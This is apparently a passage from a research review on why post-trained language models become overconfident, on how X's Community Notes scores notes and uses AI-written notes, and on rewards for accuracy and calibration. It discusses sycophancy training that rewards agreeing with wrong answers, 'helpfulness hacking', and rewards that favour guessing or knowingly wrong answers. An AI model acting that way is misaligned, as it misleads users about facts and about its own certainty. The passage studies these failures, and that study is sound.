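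Part of the reason is that RLHF often made the models more accurate, which shrinks the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stays high. The supervised models were also overconfident to begin with. When Llama3-8B answered school mathematics problems without writing out its working, it got 12% right and had a calibration error of 0.86. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence was already about 98%, which left little room for RLHF to raise it. The same calculation gives about 99% after RLHF.

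A more informative comparison comes from an extra version of Llama3-8B, for which the researchers asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn training prompts so that the reward model had confidence statements to score. This version had a higher calibration error than the supervised model in nine of the twelve comparisons. The researchers then kept those prompts but retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the calibration errors for direct answers were as follows.

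| Version of Llama3-8B | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.208 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 0.173 |
| RLHF with confidence scores, ordinary reward model | 0.222 |
| RLHF with confidence scores, retrained reward model | 0.121 |

The last two versions differ only in the reward model, so the reward model's bias towards high confidence scores caused overconfidence there. This bias seems to do much less harm when the training answers contain no confidence scores, as is usual.

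### Probability that collapses onto one answer

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, propose a different cause, which acts on token probabilities. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, a model that reflected their preferences would choose A over B 60% of the time. By Shapira and colleagues' formula, a model that starts with even odds and trains at $\beta = 5$ will choose A about 88% of the time. Preference collapse means that the model favours an answer more strongly than the raters did:

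$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(A) + \pi(B)} > P(A \succ B).$$

Xiao and colleagues argue that this tendency carries over to exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer letter, right or wrong.

Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had calibration errors of 0.14 to 0.20 on a mixture of three question sets. These models were chosen partly because they were poorly calibrated, and Meta's own version of Llama-3.1-8B was reasonably well calibrated, so we can't tell from these four how common the problem is. Further training on 3,000 questions with correct answers reduced the errors to between 0.02 and 0.07. We would expect this if preference collapse caused the overconfidence, but the same training might also correct overconfidence that had another cause. No experiment varied the amount of collapse while holding the rest of the training constant.

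One of the four models, Vicuna-7B, may even be evidence against the explanation. The paper says that all four had preference training, but its appendix describes Vicuna-7B only as a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 125,000 user-shared conversations. If Vicuna had no further training, imitation alone produced its error of 0.14.

### Overconfidence without human raters

If the incentive to give one answer every time comes from reward in general, it should also appear when a program checks the answers. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and rewarded only correct final answers. During training, the model's average confidence on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from about 88% to over 98%, measured by token probability.

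The researchers also compared the original and trained models on five mathematics tests. The overconfidence score in the table counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Average over five tests | Token probability, before → after | Stated confidence, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% → 60.4% | 46.4% → 57.4% |
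| ECE | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.435 → 0.372 |
| Overconfidence score | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.426 → 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.796 → 0.749 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that preference training makes overconfidence worse. Their overconfidence score rose when confidence was measured by token probability, but fell when it was measured by the model's stated confidence. The total calibration error (ECE) fell on both measures as the model became more accurate. The size of the increase in overconfidence is also doubtful, because the reported score of 0.362 is larger than the ECE of 0.248, and by the paper's own definition the score is one part of the ECE and can't exceed it.

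The fall in AUROC is easier to interpret. It means that, on both measures, a correct answer was less likely after training to have higher confidence than a wrong one. For stated confidence, AUROC fell to 0.532, which is close to chance, so a user who asked this model how sure it was would learn almost nothing about which answers to check.

Ma and colleagues also give a proof that, without a penalty or a bonus for variety, the best strategy is to put all the probability on a single correct response. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because a model that spreads its probability over several correct responses earns just as much reward. But where only one final answer is correct, near-certainty in that answer earns the highest reward. This is harmless on training questions the model has learned to get right, but it becomes overconfidence when the model is equally certain about new questions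 and gets many of them wrong.

No human rated anything in this training, so human judgement isn't necessary for a model to become nearly certain of its answers.

### A test of sycophantic rewards

A reward for agreeing with users could do more damage than a reward for correct answers, because it teaches the model to make false claims. Sahoo (2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*. The training prompts contained planted wrong answers. The model earned +1 for agreeing with one, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, with a bonus of up to 0.5 for words that expressed certainty. A control version learned to imitate correct answers to trivia questions. Sahoo then tested both versions and the starting model on 1,000 MMLU questions.

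| | ECE | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.097 | 0.075 to 0.126 |
| Trained on correct trivia answers | 0.099 | 0.081 to 0.130 |
| Trained to agree with wrong answers | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.135 |

The sycophantic reward raised the error by 0.006 compared with the starting model. A difference that large would arise about 38% of the time if the reward had no effect ($p = 0.38$). Compared with the control, the difference was 0.005 ($p = 0.41$). The paper's title refers to a collapse, but its text describes the change as "directional but not statistically significant".

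This isn't good evidence that sycophantic rewards are harmless, either. The training lasted only 750 steps. Before it began, the model corrected the planted error in two of the three sample conversations that Sahoo inspected, so it may have needed much more pressure to change. Sahoo calls the starting model pretrained but also mentions its instruction tuning. If it was instruction-tuned, it may already have lost some calibration. The reward also included a bonus for sounding certain, so even a large effect wouldn't have shown that rewarding agreement was the cause.

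### More confidence in its own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a model's confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They showed each post-trained model a question and one of its four options as the answer, placing the answer either in the assistant's turn or in the user's message. They then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct and measured its confidence in three ways: the probability it gave to "true", a percentage, and a choice among phrases from "very low" to "very high".

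Average confidence was 16, 18 and 27 percentage points higher, respectively, for answers in the assistant's turn, and calibration error was 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 higher. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in all four should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total was 135% to 243% for answers in the user's message and 198% to 315% for answers in the assistant's turn. The effect also appeared on mathematics problems, on TruthfulQA and, with GPT-5.2, on MMLU. GPT-5.2's confidence rose by 8, 11 and 22 points.

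The researchers inserted all four options in turn, so the model hadn't necessarily chosen any of these answers. It therefore seems to be more confident in an answer merely because the answer is presented as its own. The percentage question also changed slightly, from "the answer" to "your answer", which may account for some of the difference.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues contrast this result with sycophancy, which they would expect to make a model more confident in the user's answers. But the user's message only listed an answer and didn't claim to believe it, so a sycophantic model had little to agree with. A model could be overconfident in its own answers and still give way when a user disagrees.

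The experiment can't show whether ratings cause the effect, because it compared two ways of presenting an answer to the same models. Raters may have rewarded assistants that stood by their answers, but the models may equally have learned to do this from conversations in which people stood by theirs.

### How much of this can ratings explain?

There is strong evidence that post-training as a whole makes token probabilities overconfident, but only weak evidence that usefulness ratings are the main reason. Similar effects appear after training on checkable answers and, if Vicuna had no preference training, after imitation training. Strong optimisation for almost any reward encourages a model to give the same answer every time. Usefulness ratings are one such reward, so they probably contribute, but rewarding correct answers instead wouldn't remove this incentive.

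Ratings have a clearer link to stated confidence, because when Leng and colleagues changed only the reward model, the calibration error also changed. But in the same study, ordinary RLHF had small or favourable effects on calibration, and the supervised models were already highly overconfident on some tests.

I expect ratings to affect the certainty of a model's prose most, but none of these experiments measured it. A reward model trained on judgements like those of Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers would presumably score assertive prose higher whether or not it was true. To test this, researchers could train three copies of one supervised model on the same prompts, one with usefulness ratings, one with an answer key and one with more examples to imitate. They would then measure token probabilities, stated confidence and the certainty of the prose in each copy.

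### Does rescaling afterwards repair it?

The usual repair is temperature scaling, which is also the adjustment that Kadavath and colleagues used. A model computes a score $z_i$ for each possible answer and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number $T$ first:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. With $T = 2.5$, the value Kadavath and colleagues chose, a split of 99% to 1% between two answers becomes 86% to 14%. The developer picks the $T$ that gives the lowest calibration error on questions with known answers. The most probable answer stays the same, so the model's accuracy doesn't change.

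Xiao and colleagues applied this to their four models. They tested the result on questions from the sources they had used for tuning, and on school science questions from a different source.

| Model | ECE on familiar sources, before → after | ECE on a new source, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 → 0.113 | 0.121 → 0.068 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 → 0.060 | 0.085 → 0.022 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 → 0.067 | 0.133 → 0.116 |
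| Mistral-7B | 0.201 → 0.080 | 0.132 → 0.099 |

Temperature scaling removed 42% to 60% of the error on familiar sources. On the new source, the reduction ranged from 74% for Vicuna to only 12% for Olmo 2, so a developer can't assume that a temperature chosen on one kind of question will suit another.

The method works best when training has exaggerated every difference between answers by the same factor, because a single number can then undo the exaggeration. It can't help if training has made a false answer more probable than the true one. It also can't restore information that is missing from the confidence scores. If a model is 99% confident in both its right and wrong answers, rescaling can only lower both to the same figure.

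More flexible methods have similar limits. Sahoo used a correction in which each letter's new probability depends on the old probabilities of all four letters, and fitted it on 200 questions. On the other 800, the error fell from 0.107 to 0.042 for the sycophantic model and from 0.101 to 0.060 for the starting model. Sahoo stresses that the sycophantic model's error was still higher than the control's 0.037, but after correction it was better calibrated than the starting model. Ma and colleagues trained a small separate network to predict whether their mathematics model was right. It reduced the overconfidence score from 0.362 to 0.222, but its AUROC was only 0.575, against 0.749 for the token probabilities it was meant to improve on.

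Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest moving the model's answer into a user message before asking the model how likely the answer is to be correct. This needs no retraining and removes the extra stated confidence that comes from presenting the answer as the model's own, but the totals of 135% to 243% show that considerable overconfidence remains.

*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), which proposes another correction of this type, warns that better calibration may lead users to trust answers that are still wrong. A more basic limitation is that these methods correct the confidence figure but not the answer's wording. If a developer lowers the model's confidence in "Saturn" from 99% to 80% but doesn't display the figure, the user still reads the same unqualified sentence.

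## Are ratings a better guide to truth when opposing raters must agree?

Arena's leaderboard and most reward models give every rater's vote the same weight. Community Notes, on the social network X, uses a different rule. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The system is a useful test because raters judge helpfulness rather than accuracy, so any gain in truthfulness has to come from how X combines their ratings.

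### How X scores a note

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at the core of the system. It predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$, where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful:

$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

The baseline $\mu$ is how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and $i_u$ is how much more or less lenient this rater is. The product $f_u f_n$ measures how closely the rater's viewpoint matches the note's, and it raises the predicted rating when the two lean the same way and lowers it when they lean in opposite directions. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's own score, and X displays notes whose score passes a threshold.

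Raters don't tell X their politics, so the algorithm estimates their viewpoints from their past ratings. Li and Bakker (2026) report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that these estimates closely follow political ideology, with negative values on the left and positive ones on the right.

Suppose 80 right-leaning raters ($f_u = 1$) and 20 left-leaning raters ($f_u = -1$) judge four notes. The raters are all equally lenient, and the baseline is 0.4.

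| Note | Helpful votes, right (of 80) | Helpful votes, left (of 20) | Total | Note score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan jibe | 76 | 2 | 78 | 0.125 |
| Plain, accurate correction | 56 | 14 | 70 | 0.30 |
| Error that both sides believe | 60 | 15 | 75 | 0.35 |
| Accurate note the right dislikes | 24 | 18 | 42 | 0.20 |

The jibe gets an average rating of 0.95 from the right and 0.10 from the left. The midpoint is 0.525, which is 0.125 above the baseline, and the formula attributes the rest to viewpoint ($f_n = 0.425$). The plain correction gets 0.70 from both sides and scores 0.30, although it has eight fewer helpful votes. The right's four-to-one majority makes no difference. (The real algorithm also pulls a note's score towards zero when it has few ratings, which this example ignores.)

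A note gains nothing by pleasing whichever side has more raters. In *Supernotes*, De, Baxter and colleagues (2024) describe a real post announcing that President Biden would cancel medical debt if re-elected. One proposed note began "He's not going to do it" and cited "Commonsense.com". Another pointed out that the Supreme Court had ruled against his earlier attempt to cancel student loans. Neither had enough support to appear. De, Baxter and colleagues suggest that useful notes often fail because they are one-sided or give only part of the context.

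The other two rows of the table show what the method can't do. Suppose that accuracy the raters notice adds $a$ to a note's rating, qualities that both sides like add $c$, and partisan appeal adds $b f_u$. Then

$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + (a + c) + b f_u,$$

so the note's score is $a + c$. The partisan part has gone, but a neutral tone, a respectable-looking link or a misconception common to both sides still counts in the note's favour. The error in the third row therefore outscores the accurate correction. The formula also treats the right's dislike of the fourth note as a difference in viewpoint, which lowers the score of a note that is true.

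Requiring two sides to agree helps most when they make different mistakes. If each side independently accepted 40% of false notes, only 16% would win approval from both, but if they accepted the same 40%, requiring the second side's approval would not screen out any more false notes.

### How accurate are the notes?

The most favourable evidence comes from a 2024 study in the medical journal JAMA. The Qualcomm Institute's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* reports that reviewers working with medical specialists checked a random sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccination. They found 97.5% entirely accurate, 2% partially accurate and 0.5% inaccurate. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* gives the sample size as 205 notes, so only one was inaccurate.

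That is an impressive result for unpaid volunteers, but the topic was fairly easy. One of the researchers said the notes typically addressed obvious misinformation, and 37% of them concerned conspiracy theories. Reviewers could also compare the notes with a large body of medical research. The study provides little evidence about notes on elections, wars or breaking news.

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, used GPT-4.1 to check the sources in 634 English-language health notes that raters had found helpful. GPT-4.1 judged that about 89% of the notes had sources relevant to the post, but that only 75% also represented those sources faithfully. Two experts then examined the 89 notes that had relevant sources but misrepresented them. Some made claims that the source didn't support, some distorted its details, and others drew broader conclusions than the evidence allowed.

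The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a true note can cite a page that doesn't support it. One note responded to a claim that the American Heart Association had warned of irreversible heart disease in 90% of vaccinated people. It linked to general information about heart disease that didn't mention the vaccines. The note may well have been right, but the linked page gave raters no evidence for it.

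Wu and colleagues conclude that voters often reward fluent writing over factual rigour. Another possible explanation is that voters did not open the links. Voters' ratings did carry some information about accuracy, since only 44% of the notes they had found unhelpful passed both tests.

A third check is how often X displays notes that call a post misleading when the post may be true. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined posts that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to verify. Among posts that contributors had called misleading in a note, X displayed such a note on 27.5% of those Grok judged false and 15.5% of those it judged true. Raters therefore favoured the notes that Grok's verdicts supported, but not overwhelmingly. Some of the notes on posts judged true were probably justified, because 37.4% of the displayed ones dealt with framing, context or side details without disputing the main claim.

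Grok's verdicts are a weak standard for judging the notes, because Grok can be wrong and isn't fully independent of them. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of human-written notes cited Grok.

Some of the notes' accuracy also comes from professional fact-checkers. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) found links to fact-checkers in 7% of notes rated helpful but only 1% of those rated unhelpful. Raters were more likely to say that notes with these links had good sources, but also more likely to call their sources missing or unreliable. Citing an authority that only one side trusts can therefore make it harder for a note to get the agreement it needs.

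### Notes written by language models

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers submit notes written by AI, while people still do the rating. Li and Bakker ran an AI note writer for three months. They used Grok to search for evidence and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to decide whether a note was needed and to write it. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings. The table gives the average share of a note's ratings that were helpful or unhelpful.

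| Raters' leaning | Helpful, AI notes | Helpful, human notes | Unhelpful, AI notes | Unhelpful, human notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% | 18.0% | 28.7% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 7.6% | 18.4% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 28.6% |

All three groups preferred the AI notes, the right by the smallest margin. But only 13.1% of AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 18.0% of human notes. A smaller share of AI notes also ended up with unhelpful status (1.1% compared with 4.1%).

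Timing probably explains much of this apparent contradiction. The AI writer could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, whereas people could write at once. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. AI notes received a median of 22 ratings and human notes 51, and the scoring system pulls a note's score towards zero when it has few ratings. When Li and Bakker compared only notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, 21.6% of AI notes and 22.8% of human notes reached helpful status, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

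They also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a statistically significant but small difference. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, they gave both the same rating 71% of the time and rated the AI note higher in 54% of the remaining comparisons.

All these figures measure approval. The closest thing to a measure of accuracy is the reasons that raters could tick. Among critical ratings, raters called AI notes argumentative or biased less often than human notes (15.4% against 22.3%) and complained less often about missing or unreliable sources (21.8% against 26.5%), but marked them as incorrect about as often (24.0% against 22.6%). AI notes drew fewer critical ratings, so raters may have seen fewer errors in them overall. But the clearest improvements were in tone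 and sourcing, which raters can judge without knowing whether the note is true.

An outside rating service scored the AI notes' sources higher for factual reporting than the human notes' sources, with averages of 3.48 and 3.21 on a scale from 0 to 5, counting only the sites it covered. The AI writer's typical mistake was correcting jokes and opinions as if they were factual claims.

### What happens when people help revise AI notes?

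In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to ratings and written suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 note versions from the first three months, covering 10,600 posts.

Grok was most likely to adopt criticisms of sources (37.7% of them) and editorial changes (31.3%), and almost never adopted value judgements (1.2%). Notes generally scored higher after revision, though their scores often fell along the way. Some of this gain may be regression to the mean, because the system replaces a draft more readily when its ratings are poor. A draft that scored badly partly by chance will tend to be followed by a higher-scoring one even if the revision adds nothing.

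The researchers looked more closely at 285 revisions that had adopted at least one suggestion. Scores rose most after suggestions that challenged the main claim, concerned the rules for notes or changed the wording. The estimates for added context and criticism of sources were positive but not statistically significant. Scores rose less after suggestions from people with extreme viewpoints, as one would expect from a score that discounts partisan appeal.

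The gain did not differ significantly between suggestions that could be verified and those that could not. A verifiable suggestion can still make a note more accurate, but this result provides no evidence that the added accuracy raises its score.

Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. A major reason seems to be that too few people rated them. Collaborative notes had a median of five raters, and a note effectively needs at least ten ratings to be shown. They also tended to cover neglected posts, 76.5% of which had no other kind of note. The low success rate therefore doesn't show that human suggestions made the notes worse.

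### Training a model on cross-viewpoint agreement

Li, De and colleagues propose using these ratings to train the models that write notes, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of rater would judge a draft. The developer would then put the predicted ratings through X's formula and use the resulting note score as the reward. A draft that one side liked and the other disliked would receive a low reward.

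*Supernotes* had already tested a simpler version, without training the writer. GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 candidate notes for each post by combining existing ones. A second model, trained on 2.1 million real ratings, predicted how a simulated jury would rate each candidate, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one that passed checks for neutrality, length and links. Participants preferred it to the best existing note 75.2% of the time. They also preferred it to an ordinary AI summary 61.5% of the time, so selecting for predicted agreement seems to have made the notes more helpful to them. But participants judged only helpfulness, so the experiment doesn't show that selection made the notes more accurate.

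Developers could extend this approach to chatbots by using a reward model to predict whether opposing readers would agree about an answer. They would have to predict agreement rather than observe it because a private answer usually has only one reader. This might weaken the reward for telling each user what they want to hear, provided the simulated raters included people who disagreed with that user. It would help less with personal advice or obscure facts, where readers may not split into consistent opposing groups.

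Li, De and colleagues see "helpfulness hacking" as a serious risk in their own proposal. A model trained to maximise rated helpfulness may learn to write polished, seemingly neutral notes that are wrong if the ratings don't perfectly track accuracy. A more capable model could also assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. In the formula above, training can raise $a + c$ by making notes more accurate or by making them more appealing to everyone, and the reward is the same either way.

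The reward model may not be able to tell them apart either. In *CommunityNotes* (2025), Xing, Nakov and colleagues trained language models to predict a note's status from only the text of the post and the note. The best model reached an F1 score of about 0.92 out of 1 on English notes, so a model can evidently predict raters' approval well without opening any sources.

Li, De and colleagues suggest helping raters with AI, for example by having one model criticise a note's sources and reasoning while another defends them. This could expose errors that raters on both sides would otherwise miss, though the assistants might make the same mistakes as the note's writer. The researchers also warn that training could make all notes bland and inoffensive, and suggest rewarding some variety.

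X already uses part of this idea. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's own AI writer, which produced 52% of the notes shown as helpful in June 2026. The writer uses a version of Grok trained further on Community Notes data. For each post, it samples up to three drafts from each of two models, keeps the draft from each that another model predicts raters will like best, and later deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed.

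X also limits how many notes an AI writer may submit based on its hit rate, the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated unhelpful. A writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500. This gives developers a strong reason to avoid errors that raters notice. But a note with an error that both sides miss counts as a success and helps the writer earn a larger quota.

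## Does rewarding accuracy or calibration directly work better?

X's scoring rule changes whose approval counts, but it still rewards only approval. A developer who can check at least some facts has another option, which is to keep the usefulness reward and add a second reward for passing the check:

$$r_{\text{total}}(x,y) = r_{\text{useful}}(x,y) + w\,v(x,y).$$

Here $v$ is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails, and $w$ is the weight of the check. In the earlier example about muscle turning into fat, 60% of raters preferred the false answer, which gave it a reward advantage of 0.41. If the check never makes a mistake, any $w$ above 0.41 gives the true answer the higher total. Raters still decide between equally true answers, so the model can keep learning a clear style from them. Unlike a penalty on agreement, this reward doesn't discourage the model from agreeing with users who are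 right.

### Training on checked claims

A biography is harder to check than a one-word answer because it may contain thirty claims, some true and some false. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues had a model write several answers to each prompt, then used another model to split the answers into short claims, such as where a person was born. They checked the claims against Wikipedia or, in a version that needed no reference, used the model's own confidence as a stand-in for truth. They then paired the answers, marked the one with better-supported claims as preferred, and trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, without anyone rating the answers for usefulness. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model had an error rate 58% lower than Llama-2-chat's on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions.

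*FLAME* (2024) found two reasons why ordinary training makes long answers less factual. Imitating human-written answers teaches a model to state facts it hasn't learned, and the usual rewards favour longer, more detailed answers, which leave more room for error. Accounting for factuality in both the imitation and reward stages made answers more factual without making the model worse at following instructions.

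A model rewarded for the share of its claims that are true can raise that share by saying less. A biography of Ada Lovelace that reads only "She was born in London" is 100% accurate. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen et al., 2025) found that rewarding factual precision alone made answers less detailed or less relevant. Across six tests, rewarding precision, detail and relevance together cut the rate of false claims by an average of 23 percentage points and made answers 23% more detailed, without reducing overall helpfulness. The study measured the trade-off between accuracy and usefulness fairly directly and found none. But a language model judged the helpfulness, and the prompts asked for facts, where a user has little reason to want a false answer.

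### Making wrong guesses costly

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that developers also need to change how they grade tests. They define hallucinating as stating a plausible falsehood. When they asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

The first part of their argument is that initial training on text produces such errors even if every sentence in the text is true. They compare writing a valid statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid, and prove that, roughly,

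$$\text{error rate when writing} \;\gtrsim\; 2 \times \text{error rate when judging}.$$

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't memorised them can't tell which answers are right. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", so the second part of the argument is about why later training doesn't teach it to do so.

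Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while abstaining scores 0. Kalai and colleagues imagine two models that are identical except that one always admits when it is unsure and the other guesses. The model that guesses scores higher. Developers who use such tests to choose models and training methods therefore select for guessing.

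Subtracting points for errors changes this. If an error costs $k$ points and the model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p - k(1-p),$$

which is above zero only when $p > k/(1+k)$. With a penalty of 3, answering pays only above 75% confidence. At 60% confidence, the expected score is $0.6 - 3 \times 0.4 = -0.6$, so the model should abstain. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt such penalties and state them in the instructions. They think that separate hallucination tests would achieve little as long as the main leaderboards reward guessing.

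In a September 2025 post about the paper, OpenAI, where three of the four researchers worked, published figures that show how much the grading matters. They come from SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Haas and colleagues later corrected. OpenAI reported the percentages itself, and the last two columns apply two grading rules to them.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score per 100 questions, no penalty | Score per 100 questions, penalty of 3 |
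|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −201 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −56 |

Under the usual grading, o4-mini scores slightly higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Penalising wrong answers puts GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead, but a model that refused every question would score 0 and beat both. When GPT-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right only 46% of the time, so under this penalty it still answered too often. Whether a user would want it to abstain even more depends on how much harm an error could do, which is greater for a drug dose than for a pub quiz answer. These questions are deliberately hard, and OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the figures don't show how often its current assistants are wrong.

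Kalai and colleagues explain an incentive but don't measure how much new grading rules would reduce false answers. They also acknowledge that RLHF and direct preference optimisation have reduced some errors, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which fits InstructGPT's gain on TruthfulQA.

Their argument concerns tests with answer keys, but usefulness ratings can reward guessing even more, because raters may miss errors that an answer key would catch. Suppose a guess has a 20% chance of being right, and raters notice half of all errors and approve of every answer that looks right to them. The guess then wins approval $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 60\%$ of the time. Abstaining would do better only if more than 60% of raters approved of it, and Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers disliked refusals more than any other fault.

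### Rewarding accurate confidence

Abstention is all or nothing, and a user may prefer a doubtful answer labelled as doubtful to no answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer together with a confidence $q$. With $c$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

The second term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. It might seem that a model could exploit this reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong with 0% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated. But that earns only 0. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

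$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The model maximises its expected reward by reporting a confidence $q$ equal to $p$, the probability that its answer is correct. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct, so the calibration term doesn't reduce the incentive to be right.

Not every proper scoring rule has this property. If the log score replaces the Brier score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence still earns 0, so below about 65% confidence the model earns more by giving an answer it knows is wrong. Damani and colleagues prove that their result holds for scoring rules with bounded penalties.

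They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The table compares this reward with a reward for correctness alone. In the third row, a second model estimates the first one's confidence. The last three columns are averages over six other sets of questions.

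| | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

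The model trained only for correctness was right 63% of the time with a calibration error of 37 points, so its stated confidence was close to 100% on nearly every answer. Adding the Brier term lowered accuracy by less than one point and almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA. Training can therefore improve calibration with little loss of accuracy, at least on short questions with an answer key.

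The improvement only partly carried over to other questions, where confidence was still 21 points off on average. The separate confidence model did almost as well on that measure, but it was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The comparison also slightly favours the new reward, because the model trained for correctness was never trained to state its confidence. Damani and colleagues counted a HotpotQA answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so a right answer worded differently would have been marked wrong.

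On mathematics, the Brier term lowered the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The researchers also tried a short warm-up, in which the model first imitated discussions of uncertainty written by a stronger model. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly. They suspect the warm-up made the model forget some of what it knew.

In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) measured confidence using token probabilities instead of the model's stated confidence. They trained mathematics models with GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. As accuracy rose, the models became worse at giving correct answers more confidence than wrong ones.

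The researchers trace this to how the algorithm treats a pair of answers, one right and one wrong. If $t$ is the model's confidence in the right answer minus its confidence in the wrong one, GRPO in effect minimises $-t$. Widening a gap that already favours the right answer reduces this loss as much as narrowing a gap that favours the wrong answer by the same amount, so training can make progress on easy questions and leave confident errors in place. Wang and colleagues instead minimise $\ln(1 + e^{-t/\tau})$, where $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss changes. With $\tau = 1$, a pair with $t = -2$, where the model favours the wrong answer, has about seven times as much influence on training as a pair with $t = 2$.

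Their 1.5-billion-parameter model ranked its answers up to 15% better than one trained with GRPO, with similar or better accuracy. But part of the method may not suit factual questions. To keep training stable, it ignores wrong answers that the original model was especially likely to give, on the assumption that their reasoning is correct except for a small slip. That may be true in mathematics, but the most likely wrong answer to a question about cracking your knuckles is the popular myth, which this rule would leave uncorrected.

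### Confidence in every claim

A single confidence figure isn't much use for a long answer, because a biography can be right about a person's birthplace but wrong about their awards. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a model to list its claims before writing, each with its own confidence figure. VeriScore, a checking program, looked for evidence on each claim. Another model then corrected the figures to above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 where the evidence was inconclusive, and near 0 for unsupported claims.

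For the calibration stage, the researchers paired each list with a copy that had the same claims and corrected confidence figures, and trained the model to prefer the copy. The final stage rewarded factual accuracy. With $z_k$ equal to 1 if claim $k$ is true and 0 if it is false, the reward for a list of $N$ claims is

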